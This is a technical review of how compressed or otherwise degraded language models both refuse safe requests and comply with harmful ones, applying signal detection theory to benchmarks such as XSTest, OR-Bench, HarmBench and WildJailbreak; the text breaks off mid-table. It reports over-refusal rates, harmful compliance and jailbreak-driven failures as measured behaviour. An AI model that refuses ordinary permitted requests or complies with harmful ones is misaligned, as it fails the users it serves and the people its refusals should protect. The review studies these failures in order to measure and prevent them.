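# When degraded language models refuse safe requests and comply with harmful ones

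## Refusal, its two errors, and ways a model degrades

Developers train chatbots built on large language models to refuse some requests and answer the rest. The decision is easy to get wrong because harmless and harmful requests often use the same words. A programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a frozen program, and the model should answer. It should refuse a request for advice on killing a person, which uses the same verb. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used test built from contrasts like this one.

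Since either kind of request can meet with an answer or a refusal, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe request** | Correct answer | False refusal |
| **Harmful request** | False compliance | Correct refusal |

False refusal is declining a request that the model should answer. The literature also calls it over-refusal, exaggerated safety or false rejection. False compliance is answering a request that the model should refuse, also known as under-refusal or harmful compliance. Each error has its own rate, with its own denominator. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define the first as the probability of a refusal given a benign prompt, and the second as the probability of unsafe content given a toxic one. (On that second definition a harmless reply to a harmful request is no error at all. Other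 researchers count any non-refusal, which gives higher numbers.)

A single refusal rate over a mix of safe and harmful prompts does not separate the two errors, refusing safe requests and complying with harmful ones. If half the prompts are harmful and a model refuses half of all the prompts, it may have refused exactly the harmful ones, or it may have refused at random.

Replies don't always fit the table. Röttger and colleagues added a category for partial refusal, such as when a model first objects to "killing time" at an airport and then suggests ways to do it. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) call refusal a "false binary", since a model can respond usefully without giving the harmful part of an answer. Most research on degraded models still uses the two-way split because it lets researchers count the two errors.

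### Why developers expect a trade-off

Models learn to refuse late in their training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's traditional method, which treats every prompt as either safe or unsafe and teaches the model to comply fully with safe prompts and decline unsafe ones. The model first imitates example replies (supervised fine-tuning), then writes its own and is rewarded for complying or refusing correctly (reinforcement learning). For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so a partial but harmless answer can also earn credit. The two-by-two table therefore fits the older method better than the newer one.

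Under either recipe, the model has to generalise from a finite number of examples, and many harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks how similar toxic prompts and merely toxic-looking prompts are to a model during safety training. The similarity was high throughout and ordinary fine-tuning did not reduce it, so teaching the model to refuse toxic prompts also taught it to refuse toxic-looking ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports a similar pattern at the level of phrases: the closer a benign request is in meaning to the cues that trigger refusal, the more likely the model is to refuse it. Röttger and colleagues suspect that the models they tested rely on a cruder rule, such as "killing, therefore refuse", instead of working out what the whole sentence means. They call this lexical overfitting.

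Kim and Kumar (2026) open *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* with the usual expectation that safety training improves behaviour on harmful prompts but increases refusals of harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a stark case, in which training the open model Qwen3-8B on refusals of harmful political requests cut the average rate of unsafe responses on broader harmful prompts from 26 per cent to 0.1 per cent but raised false refusals on XSTest from 2 per cent to 74 per cent.

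We can state the expectation precisely on a graph, with the share of safe prompts a model refuses on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful prompts it refuses on the vertical axis. Each model is a single point on this graph, called its operating point. A model that answers everything is at the bottom left, one that refuses everything is at the top right, and a perfect one is at the top left. A model on the diagonal from bottom left to top right refuses safe and harmful prompts at the same rate, so its refusals are unrelated to harm.

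If a model's ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones stays fixed, changing how much apparent harm it needs before it refuses reduces one error and increases the other. As this threshold varies, the model's operating point traces a curve from the bottom left to the top right, bowed towards the ideal corner. For example, a model that refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 safe ones might refuse 96 and 21 if made more cautious, or 80 and 4 if made more permissive.

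Suppose instead that the model comes to refuse 75 of the harmful prompts and 25 of the safe ones. It now makes more of both errors. A change in caution could not have caused this, because the curve rises from left to right, so no point on it is both below and to the right of another. The model must have moved to a worse curve, nearer the diagonal. This is a joint failure, meaning that both error rates are higher than those of the same model undegraded, on the same prompts. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) draw the same contrast in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, where they describe a loss of "discriminative capacity rather than a directional shift". Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, has separate measures for discrimination (d') and threshold (c). Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) apply it to refusal in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability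 in LLM Safety*, counting a refused harmful request as a hit and a refused safe request as a false alarm.

The comparison with the same model matters because comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones, which looks like a strong trade-off. Across 21 open models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between false refusal and harmful compliance (−0.03). These results may not conflict, because the two audits covered different models and scored harmful prompts differently. Several models in the second audit also had harmful compliance near zero, which leaves little variation to correlate with false refusal. More importantly, models differ in how well they separate the two kinds of request as well as in how cautious they are. On OR-Bench prompts,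 Airavata-7B refused 41 per cent of the benign requests and still gave unsafe content for 12 per cent of the toxic ones, whereas Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1 per cent on both. Airavata was an uncompressed model that separated the two kinds of request poorly, so two high error rates are not by themselves evidence of degradation.

### What can degrade a model

A language model consists of layers of numbers called weights, which are set in training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. When the model processes a prompt, each layer combines its weights with the previous layer's output to produce new numbers called activations, which differ for every prompt. Any information the model has computed about a request at a given moment is in its activations. In many models, the activations include a refusal direction. Researchers can trigger refusal by adding this direction and suppress refusal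 by removing it.

The model uses its last activations to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Under greedy decoding, or "temperature zero", the software always picks the most probable token. Most of the tests discussed here use greedy decoding so that random sampling doesn't affect the comparison between two versions of a model. Replies are still not stable, because a tiny numerical change can replace an early token, and the model then continues from a different beginning.

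A model is degraded when its weights, working memory or input conditions differ from those under which its developers trained and tested its refusals. This can happen in five common ways.

**Quantization** stores the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of sixteen values. If a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the permitted values might be 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.34 would become 0.3. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, about a quarter of the original's size, and that third parties often make them with a single command. People usually check that such a copy is still capable, but assume without testing that it still refuses as it should. Each combination of method and settings produces a separate build, and two builds with the same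 number of bits can contain quite different rounding errors. Some schemes also round the activations, which the survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists separately from weight-only quantization.

**Pruning** removes parts of the model. Unstructured pruning zeroes the individual weights that seem to matter least. One popular method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, as *Enhancing Large Multimodal Models with Adaptive Sparsity and KV Cache Compression* (2025) explains. Structured pruning removes whole components, and depth pruning removes entire layers. After cuts this large, engineers often do some retraining to repair the damage, which *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) calls healing. Healing complicates the study of refusal because it can change both error rates by itself, and the retraining data may or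 may not include examples of refusals.

**Cache compression** shrinks the model's working memory without changing its weights. To generate each token, a model uses information from all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. For each earlier token, every layer stores two lists of numbers: a key, which determines how much attention the token receives, and a value, which is what the layer reads from it. The layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, a weighted average of the values, where Q is the current token's query, K and V are the stored keys and values, and d is the vector length. Storing K and V in a key-value cache avoids recomputing them at every step, but the cache grows with the text and takes up most of the memory in long contexts. Operators therefore round its entries to perhaps 4 or 2 bits, which introduces an error into every attention score. These errors differ from prompt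 to prompt, whereas rounding the weights introduces a single, permanent set of errors.

**Long inputs** place the same request among thousands of tokens of other material, and attention has to pick it out. The model and its memory format are unchanged. Developers may have tested the model's refusals mainly on short prompts. Every prompt in XSTest, for example, is a single sentence.

**Unfamiliar input** covers languages, dialects and phrasings that were rare in safety training. Lexical overfitting could cause both errors here. A model that relies on alarming words may comply with a harmful request if it has not learned to associate the wording with harm, and may refuse a safe request that contains a familiar alarming word. For both unfamiliar and long inputs, the undegraded baseline is the same model given the same request in its familiar or short form.

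### The prompt sets

XSTest comes closest to a test designed to measure both errors together, because it matches safe prompts with unsafe ones. It has 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions and historical events. Small edits to these produced 200 unsafe counterparts, so a model can't do well on both sets by reacting to vocabulary. The questions are all short, in English and without any preceding conversation, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the test can expose weaknesses but not establish general strength. The set is now easy for strong models, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FalseReject*. It can still show degradation, because a model that starts with almost no false refusals has plenty of room to get worse. But slight damage should show first on borderline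 prompts, and XSTest has few of those for a strong model.

For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues had a lightly restricted model write toxic requests in ten categories and rewrite each as five safe ones. They kept the rewrites that a majority of three other models judged harmless. The benchmark contains 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts. It can therefore measure both errors on far more prompts than XSTest, but its safe and toxic prompts are not matched pairs, and its labels depend on the accuracy of the three judges. Cui and colleagues estimate that nearly 2 per cent of the "safe" prompts may really be toxic, so some correct refusals may be counted as false ones. Refusal rates on the hard subset are also high because its prompts were selected for having been refused, so they are a poor guide to how often a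 model refuses ordinary users.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, to compare attacks and defences on equal terms. The behaviours range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violation. The benchmark measures false compliance but has no safe prompts, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Researchers can take safe prompts from another set, but then the two groups also differ in topic, length and style, and a model may separate them by those features rather than by harmfulness.

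*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, which adds jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in a story, a role or a false justification to get past refusal. The dataset has about 262,000 prompts with replies, of four types: direct harmful requests, direct benign requests that resemble them, harmful requests in jailbreak style, and benign requests in jailbreak style. Its separate test sets hold 2,000 harmful and 250 benign prompts in jailbreak style (Kaya's study lists 210 benign ones). A degraded model that refuses more jailbreaks may only be reacting to their style, and the benign prompts can reveal this by showing whether it also refuses harmless requests in that style. However, language models wrote the prompts, some of the supposedly harmful ones are mild, and elaborate disguises are not typical of what people ask.

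XSTest and OR-Bench also test each prompt in isolation. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) observes that such benchmarks measure how often a model refuses safe requests, but not whether it would make the same decision if a request were harmlessly reworded.

Comparing a degraded model with the original on both safe and harmful prompts lets us study when degradation increases both errors, and why. The degraded model might no longer distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, or it might still distinguish them but respond wrongly. These two failures can look identical if we see only the model's responses.

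## How lost discrimination differs from a moved threshold

When a model refuses more safe requests and also complies with more harmful ones, a change in caution cannot be the whole cause. The two error rates alone don't show how much discrimination the model has lost or whether its threshold also moved, so signal detection theory converts them into separate measures of discrimination and threshold.

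Psychologists first applied signal detection theory to perception, for instance to listeners judging whether a burst of noise contained a faint tone. The theory assumes that every trial produces an internal quantity, such as apparent loudness, and that the listener says yes when it exceeds a threshold. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an industrial example of why the distinction matters. Quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty. Remedies for that would not work if they had instead become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones.

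To apply the theory to refusals, we treat a harmful prompt as the signal and a refusal as the "yes". We suppose that the model gives every prompt an internal score for how harmful it seems, and refuses when the score exceeds the threshold. Harmful prompts score higher on average, but some look innocent and some safe prompts look alarming, so the two groups' scores overlap and any threshold produces errors.

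### The two measures

The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe prompts that it refuses, so it is the false refusal rate. The false compliance rate is 1 − H. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1: z(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(5%) is −1.64. The measures of discrimination and threshold are then:

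d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

If the scores for harmful and safe prompts follow bell curves with the same spread, d' is the distance between the two average scores, in standard deviations. It is 0 when the model refuses harmful and safe prompts at the same rate. The threshold measure, c, is the threshold's signed distance from the midpoint between the two averages. When c is 0, the model refuses safe prompts as often as it complies with harmful ones. A lower c means it refuses more of both kinds of prompt.

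In the earlier example, the model that refused 90 per cent of harmful prompts and 10 per cent of safe ones has a d' of 2.56 and a c of 0. The more cautious version, which refused 96 per cent of harmful prompts and 21 per cent of safe ones, has the same d' but a c of −0.47. The version that made more of both errors, refusing 75 and 25 per cent, still has a c of 0, but its d' is only 1.35.

Neither number directly measures anything inside the model. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that d' measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, not the ability to recognise harm. A model that reacted only to alarming words could have a high d' if those words appeared mostly in the harmful prompts.

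Ordinary accuracy depends on both discrimination and threshold. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) applied the same formulas to a related task, in which models predict whether they will refuse a request and then receive it in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B discriminated better than GPT-5.2, with a d' of 3.29 against 2.40. But only 80.0 per cent of Llama's predictions were right, against 88.9 per cent of GPT-5.2's, because Llama predicted refusal much too readily (c = −0.86).

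### Noise and threshold moves in a worked example

A model that refuses 95 per cent of harmful prompts and 5 per cent of safe ones has a d' of 3.29. Its threshold is halfway between the average scores for harmful and safe prompts, 1.64 standard deviations from each. If degradation doubles the spread of the scores but leaves the averages and the threshold unchanged, the threshold is only 0.82 standard deviations from each average. Because 20.5 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, both error rates rise from 5 to 20.5 per cent.

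The table compares this with two versions of the model in which only the threshold moves.

| | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| Spread of scores doubled | 79.5% | 20.5% | 1.64 | 0 |
| Threshold lowered | 99.3% | 20.5% | 3.29 | −0.82 |
| Threshold raised | 79.5% | 0.7% | 3.29 | +0.82 |

Someone who tested only safe prompts could not tell the noisy model from the more cautious one, since both refuse 20.5 per cent of them. With only harmful prompts, the noisy model would look the same as the more permissive one.

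If degradation adds independent random noise to each score, the variances add, so doubling the spread takes noise with a standard deviation about 1.7 times that of the original scores. Noise with half the original standard deviation would raise both error rates only from 5 to about 7 per cent.

### When noise raises only one error

Both errors rose in the example because both started below 50 per cent. If a group's average score is a distance D above the threshold (negative if below) and its spread is s, the model refuses a share Φ(D/s) of that group, where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. Zero-mean noise increases s without changing D, so D/s shrinks towards 0 and every group's refusal rate moves towards 50 per cent, whether it started above or below.

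Noise therefore reduces an error rate that was already above 50 per cent. Consider a model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful prompts and 60 per cent of safe ones. If the spread of its scores doubles, it refuses about 88 per cent of the harmful prompts and 55 per cent of the safe ones. False compliance has risen from 1 to 12 per cent, but false refusal has fallen, so there is no joint failure even though d' has halved from 2.07 to 1.04. Some real models also refuse more than half of safe prompts, including the Qwen3-8B model that refused 74 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts after its training on political requests.

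The cautious model's threshold has not moved relative to the average scores, although the results resemble those of a higher threshold. The model refuses both harmful and safe requests less often, and c rises from −1.29 to −0.64. The value of c changed because its unit is the standard deviation, which doubled. One way to tell the two cases apart is to divide c by d', because a threshold move changes this ratio and noise of this kind leaves it unchanged (−0.62 here).

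A real threshold move can also hide a loss of discrimination. The model in the earlier example refuses 95 per cent of harmful prompts and 5 per cent of safe ones. If the spread of its scores doubles and its threshold also rises to the average score of the harmful prompts, it still refuses 5 per cent of safe prompts but only 50 per cent of harmful ones. The false refusal rate is unchanged even though d' has halved.

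So joint failure and lost discrimination are not the same thing. Every joint failure lowers d', because z(H) falls and z(FA) rises. But d' can fall a long way without a joint failure, if one error was already very common or if the threshold moved too. (Balanced scores, which average the two rates of correct decisions, don't settle the matter, since a threshold move can lower them as well.)

### What d' assumes

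According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' is independent of the threshold if both groups of scores are normally distributed and have the same standard deviation. If either condition fails, d' changes with the threshold even when the overlap between the groups stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal standard deviations especially doubtful.

Suppose that safe prompts score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful prompts score 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The wider spread for harmful prompts is plausible, because they may range from blatant to heavily disguised. With the threshold at 2, the model refuses 69 per cent of harmful prompts and 2.3 per cent of safe ones, which gives a d' of 2.5. With the threshold at 0, it refuses 93 per cent of harmful prompts and 50 per cent of safe ones, and d' falls by 40 per cent to 1.5, although only the threshold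 has moved. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* describes a more extreme case, in which an observer can detect the signal better than chance but has a d' of zero when the threshold is low enough.

A single pair of refusal rates can't show whether the equal-variance condition holds. Testing it requires pairs from the same model at several thresholds. In experiments on people, researchers get these by asking for confidence ratings, then check whether d' is about the same at each level of confidence. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* did this for individual listeners and shows one who met the condition and another who clearly did not. Uneven curves like the second listener's have been found in a number of fields, according to *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses*.

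The argument that moving the threshold cannot make a model both refuse more safe requests and comply with more harmful ones assumes only that refusal depends on one score and one threshold. It holds whatever the shape of the two score distributions, so they need not be normal or have equal spread. Those conditions matter when we measure how much discrimination the model has lost.

If a model refuses every harmful prompt, z(H) is infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a common correction, which adds half a refusal to each group's count and one prompt to its total. This keeps d' finite, but makes its maximum lower for smaller test sets. A model that made no errors would score about 5.7 on all of XSTest, but only about 3.6 on 8 unsafe and 20 safe prompts. A comparison of d' before and after degradation should therefore use the same prompts both times.

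### System prompts mostly move the threshold

Gupta and Tanwisuth (November 2026) provide the clearest measurements of threshold moves in refusal. They tested models that were not degraded, and varied the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) while keeping the users' requests the same.

They wrote system prompts of eight families, each with its own priority:

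- answer directly where possible
- refuse requests that may enable harm
- ask for clarification when the intent is unclear
- answer only when the evidence is sufficient
- follow higher-ranking instructions over lower ones
- treat quoted or retrieved text as untrusted
- offer limited, safe help
- analyse harmful text without following it

Each family had prompts at three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones stated when it applied, and the third level added what to do in unclear cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 system prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models. Ten were open-weight and answered 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest (600 harmful and 250 safe) under every system prompt. The other three were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model given only the reply sorted it into one of six types, and the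 researchers counted only outright refusals as refusals.

As expected, the threshold was lower under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts in all 13 models. Average c fell from 0.553 to 0.302. For a model with a d' of 2.4, about the average in the study, that drop would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74 to 82 per cent and refusals of safe ones from 4 to 7 per cent. Clearer instructions also lowered the threshold, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback. Average d' hardly differed between these three levels of clarity (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

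To compare these effects, Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated partial eta squared, which is the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside the variation explained by the other factors. They calculated it for all 13 models, for the ten open-weight models alone, and for all 13 models on a matched set of 28 requests.

| Models and requests | What varied | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|---|
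| All 13 models, all their requests | Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| | Clarity | .014 | .188 |
| Ten open-weight models, 850 requests | Prompt family | .063 | .360 |
| | Clarity | .002 | .260 |
| All 13 models, same 28 requests | Prompt family | .060 | .215 |
| | Clarity | .013 | .098 |

In every comparison, the system prompt affected the threshold several times as much as it affected discrimination. Clarity had no statistically significant effect on d' in any of the three. Prompt family had a small but statistically significant effect on d', and its direction varied between models. "Answer" prompts gave a d' of 2.46, compared with 2.25 for "evidence" prompts and 2.28 for "clarify" prompts. This difference may not be a real change in discrimination, because "answer" prompts also produced the highest threshold, and a higher threshold inflates d' if scores for harmful prompts are more widely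 spread than scores for safe ones.

The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt, with an effect of .914 on d' and .942 on c. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, tested on the same 850 requests, had d' values of 2.29 (Llama 3.3) and 0.98 (a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1). No system prompt in the study changed d' by nearly that much.

The evidence for the three frontier models is much weaker. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested them on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests. The matched set had 20 safe requests and 8 unsafe ones, so a different decision on one unsafe request would change H by 12.5 percentage points. The estimates of 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5 do not support a confident ranking of these models against each other or against the open-weight models, whose test requests included some from HarmBench. The main finding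 does not depend on these three models, since it is at least as strong in the other ten.

The scoring also affects the absolute values in two ways. About a third of all replies asked the user for clarification, and the analysis counts these as non-refusals, so a model that answers a harmful request with a question gets the same score as one that carries it out. The automatic judge also agreed with a human rater on only 72 of 105 replies. Most of the disagreement was over 22 replies that only the human counted as safe help. This matters less here because the judge classed just six of them as refusals.

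If degradation has only moved a model's threshold, an operator could probably move it back by changing the system prompt. In a model that has lost discrimination, the same change would most likely reduce either refusals of safe requests or compliance with harmful ones while increasing the other. Nobody in this study tried this on a degraded model.

### Shrunken margins and scattered margins

The two rates summarise many individual decisions, and compression changes some of these and not others. To see which, let m be a prompt's margin, its score minus the threshold. The model refuses if m is positive and answers if m is negative. Suppose that degradation changes every margin in the same way:

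m' = a·m + b, with a greater than 0

If b is 0 and a is 0.5, every margin shrinks by half, so 2 becomes 1 and −2 becomes −1. No margin changes sign, so no decision changes. The same is true for any smaller positive a, as long as b stays at 0.

Now let b be −0.5. A margin of 0.8 becomes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the model answers a prompt that it used to refuse. The same happens to every prompt with a margin between 0 and −b/a, which is 1 here. No prompt flips the other way, because halving a negative margin and then subtracting 0.5 leaves it negative. If b is positive, all the flips are from answering to refusing. Either way, the prompts keep their order from least to most harmful-looking, so the model acts as if its threshold had shifted by −b/a. One error rate rises, the other falls, and the curve of possible operating points stays the same.

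Flips in both directions require something that differs from prompt to prompt. We can add a random term e, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ:

m' = a·m + b + e

With a = 1 and b = 0, a prompt flips when e opposes its margin and is larger. If e is normally distributed, this happens with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), which is 50 per cent for a prompt exactly at the threshold, 16 per cent at a distance of one σ, 2.3 per cent at two and 0.1 per cent at three. Prompts on both sides of the threshold can flip, so the model may answer harmful prompts that it barely refused before and refuse safe prompts that it barely answered. Shrinkage now matters too, because if margins halve while the noise stays the same size, a prompt that was two σ from the threshold flips 16 per cent of the time instead of 2.3 per cent.

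The rounding errors in a build's weights are permanent, so they are "random" only in the sense that their effect varies between prompts in a way unrelated to the margin. A systematic change could also raise both error rates if it lowered the scores of harmful prompts and raised those of safe ones. The formula doesn't cover this case because it uses the same a and b for all prompts.

Flips do not always make a model worse, because a flip corrects an error if the original decision was wrong. The two error rates reflect only the net result, so a model can change many decisions without visibly changing either rate.

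### Where flips occur in compressed models

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced flips as a measure of damage in compressed language models. On multiple-choice questions, a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B was more likely to change its answer if the original had given its top two options similar probabilities. The gap between the top two probabilities was also smaller, on average, when a model's answer was wrong, so wrong answers should be easier to overturn.

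The most detailed test of the noise formula concerns reward models, which score replies so that software can pick the best one. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized eight reward models to 4 bits by several methods and compared their choices before and after on 2,985 pairs of replies. Quantization changed between 1.1 and 12.3 per cent of the choices. In one quantized version of a 1-billion-parameter model, 4 per cent of the choices changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points because 60 choices went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

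In each of 30 combinations of model and method, at least 88.9 per cent of these flips occurred in comparisons that were already close, with an original margin of less than two σ. The share of comparisons this close fell from 24.9 per cent in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 7.0 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter one, and flips became rarer too. Wrong choices were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to flip as right ones, but there were far more right choices, so most builds still lost more right choices than they gained.

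The bell curve predicted the number of flips less accurately than the size of the margin predicted which choices would flip. Shewale and colleagues found that the formula overestimated the number of flips in all 30 combinations, typically by 20 to 45 per cent. But it underestimated the number for some judges that are ordinary generative models and choose by producing an "A" or a "B". In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6 per cent of choices would flip, but 37.6 per cent did, including many with margins of three to five σ. Refusal is also a decision by a generative model, so this exception is a reason not to rely on the exact curve for refusals.

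The fit can be much closer for single tokens. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) studied two language models that fill in several tokens at once. Where the original model's margin was below 0.1, quantization changed 47 per cent of the tokens in one model and 51 per cent in the other. Noise with no preferred direction should change about half of such near ties. A bell curve fitted to the data had an average error of 0.1 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other.

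Compression can shift a model's margins in one direction as well as add noise to them. Wu and colleagues proposed that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion. Khan and Tiwari (2026) tested this in *Sirius-Tiamat* with a decision encoder, a small model that reads a text, a question and a list of options and gives each option a probability in a single pass. They fitted a straight line to the margins before and after compression. With 4-bit weights the slope was 1.01, so the margins did not shrink in proportion. Instead, they fell by a constant 0.43 and scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 1.30, and 5.4 per cent of decisions flipped. At 3 bits the drop was 1.23, the standard deviation was 2.47, and 15.3 per cent of decisions flipped.

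Khan and Tiwari measure the margin in favour of whichever option the original model chose, so the constant drop weakens every decision, unlike the offset b in the formula above, which shifts them all in one direction. Noise alone might explain part of the drop, because random changes to the scores of several rival options tend to raise the highest of those scores.

With the top eight layers removed, by contrast, the slope was 0.11, so almost nine tenths of each margin had disappeared. Yet only 2.4 per cent of decisions changed, because the scatter was also small, at 0.21. Across all the kinds of compression compared, the original margin was a good predictor of which decisions would flip. When a flipped item was paired at random with an unflipped one, the flipped item had the smaller original margin in 72 to 99 per cent of pairs.

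Unfamiliar input can add to the damage. On the kinds of task the encoder was trained for, its median margin was 5.7 and one 4-bit build changed 4.3 per cent of decisions. On questions from public benchmarks, which it had not been trained on, the median margin was 0.7 and the same build changed 21.4 per cent. *HiFA4* (2026) also found that rounding the attention computation to 4 bits narrowed margins, even on questions the model still answered correctly. An accuracy test would miss this narrowing, which could let a further disturbance flip more answers.

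Research on social bias comes somewhat closer to refusal, because in some of its tests the right response is to decline to choose. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared 50 quantized builds with the ten models they came from. They measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread its probability over the options. Quantization flipped 10 to 20 per cent of the most uncertain answers and, on most datasets, less than 2 per cent of the most confident ones. On a test about social stigmas, where the models gave almost all their probability to "cannot answer", under 1 per cent of answers flipped. Answers changed from biased to unbiased as well as the reverse, and up to 21 per cent could flip with no significant change in the overall bias score.

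Hua and colleagues also trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, and more of its answers then flipped. This suggests that uncertainty causes flips, though the training may have changed other things too. Unlike Shewale and colleagues, they found no advantage for larger models. Both findings could be true if size helps only where it widens the margins, which it may do when models compare replies but not when they answer questions about social groups.

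If flips happen mainly at small margins, a degraded model should mostly repeat mistakes that the original already made or nearly made. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports this pattern for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. When quantized agents called tools that did not exist, only 0.18 per cent of the failures were of a kind that the original had not already shown. If refusals followed the same pattern, a degraded model would newly refuse safe prompts that the original had almost refused, and newly comply with harmful prompts that the original had almost answered.

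None of these experiments tests refusal. They count choices between replies, options, tokens or tools, where the margin is easy to define. A refusal develops over the first words of a free reply, so researchers must first decide which internal quantity to treat as its margin. Xu and colleagues apply the noise formula to refusal, with a flip probability below 5 per cent for margins above 1.65 σ and above 25 per cent for margins below 0.67 σ. They suggest that if a single layer decides refusals, different prompts will have similar margins, and many refusals will fail together once the noise reaches a certain level. But they assume this relationship and do not measure the margins. Their formula also covers only prompts that the model originally refused. For the model to start refusing safe requests as well, some safe prompts must be close enough to the threshold to flip the other way. Kaya tests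 directly, in 4-bit chat models, whether rounding has any effect on refusals beyond that of noise.

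## Measuring both errors on the same model

Researchers need four refusal rates to detect a joint failure: the original model's on harmful and on safe prompts, and the degraded model's on the same two sets. Some compression studies publish only the two rates for harmful prompts.

The safe and harmful prompts should also be matched, as they are in XSTest. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), one safety-trained model refused 76.0 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 9.2 per cent of its safe ones, which gives a d' of 2.0. *Safety for Whom?* used 1,539 held-out pairs, each with one request the model should refuse and one it should answer.

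### Testing the same prompts twice

Since both versions of the model receive the same prompts, we can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose a model refuses 20 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts before compression and 30 afterwards. If we treat these as two unrelated samples, the rise from 8 to 12 per cent could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Suppose also that 12 prompts changed from answered to refused and only 2 changed the other way. If compression made refusal neither more nor less likely overall, each of these 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3 per cent of the time.

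This calculation is the exact McNemar test. It ignores the 236 prompts on which the two versions agree, because they don't indicate the direction of change. The smallest split that reaches the usual 5 per cent level is six prompts changing in one direction and none in the other, so on XSTest's safe prompts a rise of less than 2.4 percentage points cannot be significant. To establish a joint failure, both error rates must rise significantly.

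*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a paired design. The researchers studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, and tested whether running fewer of these to save time weakens refusal. They gave the same 472 harmful requests to the original and faster versions, with greedy decoding, and counted how many responses changed from refusal to compliance and how many changed the other way. Their main analysis made 21 comparisons, so they applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

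They also ran the original models four more times with the prompts in a different order, because GPU calculations vary slightly with how the software batches prompts. The net change between runs never exceeded 2.75 percentage points. By contrast, running three experts per token instead of four raised one model's harmful compliance by 18.4 points under a jailbreak that told it not to refuse. Two annotators who did not know which version had written each reply put the rise at 13.6 points, so the effect was real but smaller than the automatic judge's scores indicated. Potraghloo and colleagues measured false refusals separately, on XSTest.

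### What each summary hides

The table shows three ways that a model could degrade. It assumes that every flip on harmful prompts goes from refusal to compliance.

| Version | Harmful refused | Safe refused | Balanced score | d' | c | Refusals lost per 100 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 3.29 | 0 | – |
| Only false refusal rises | 95% | 45% | 0.75 | 1.77 | −0.76 | 0 |
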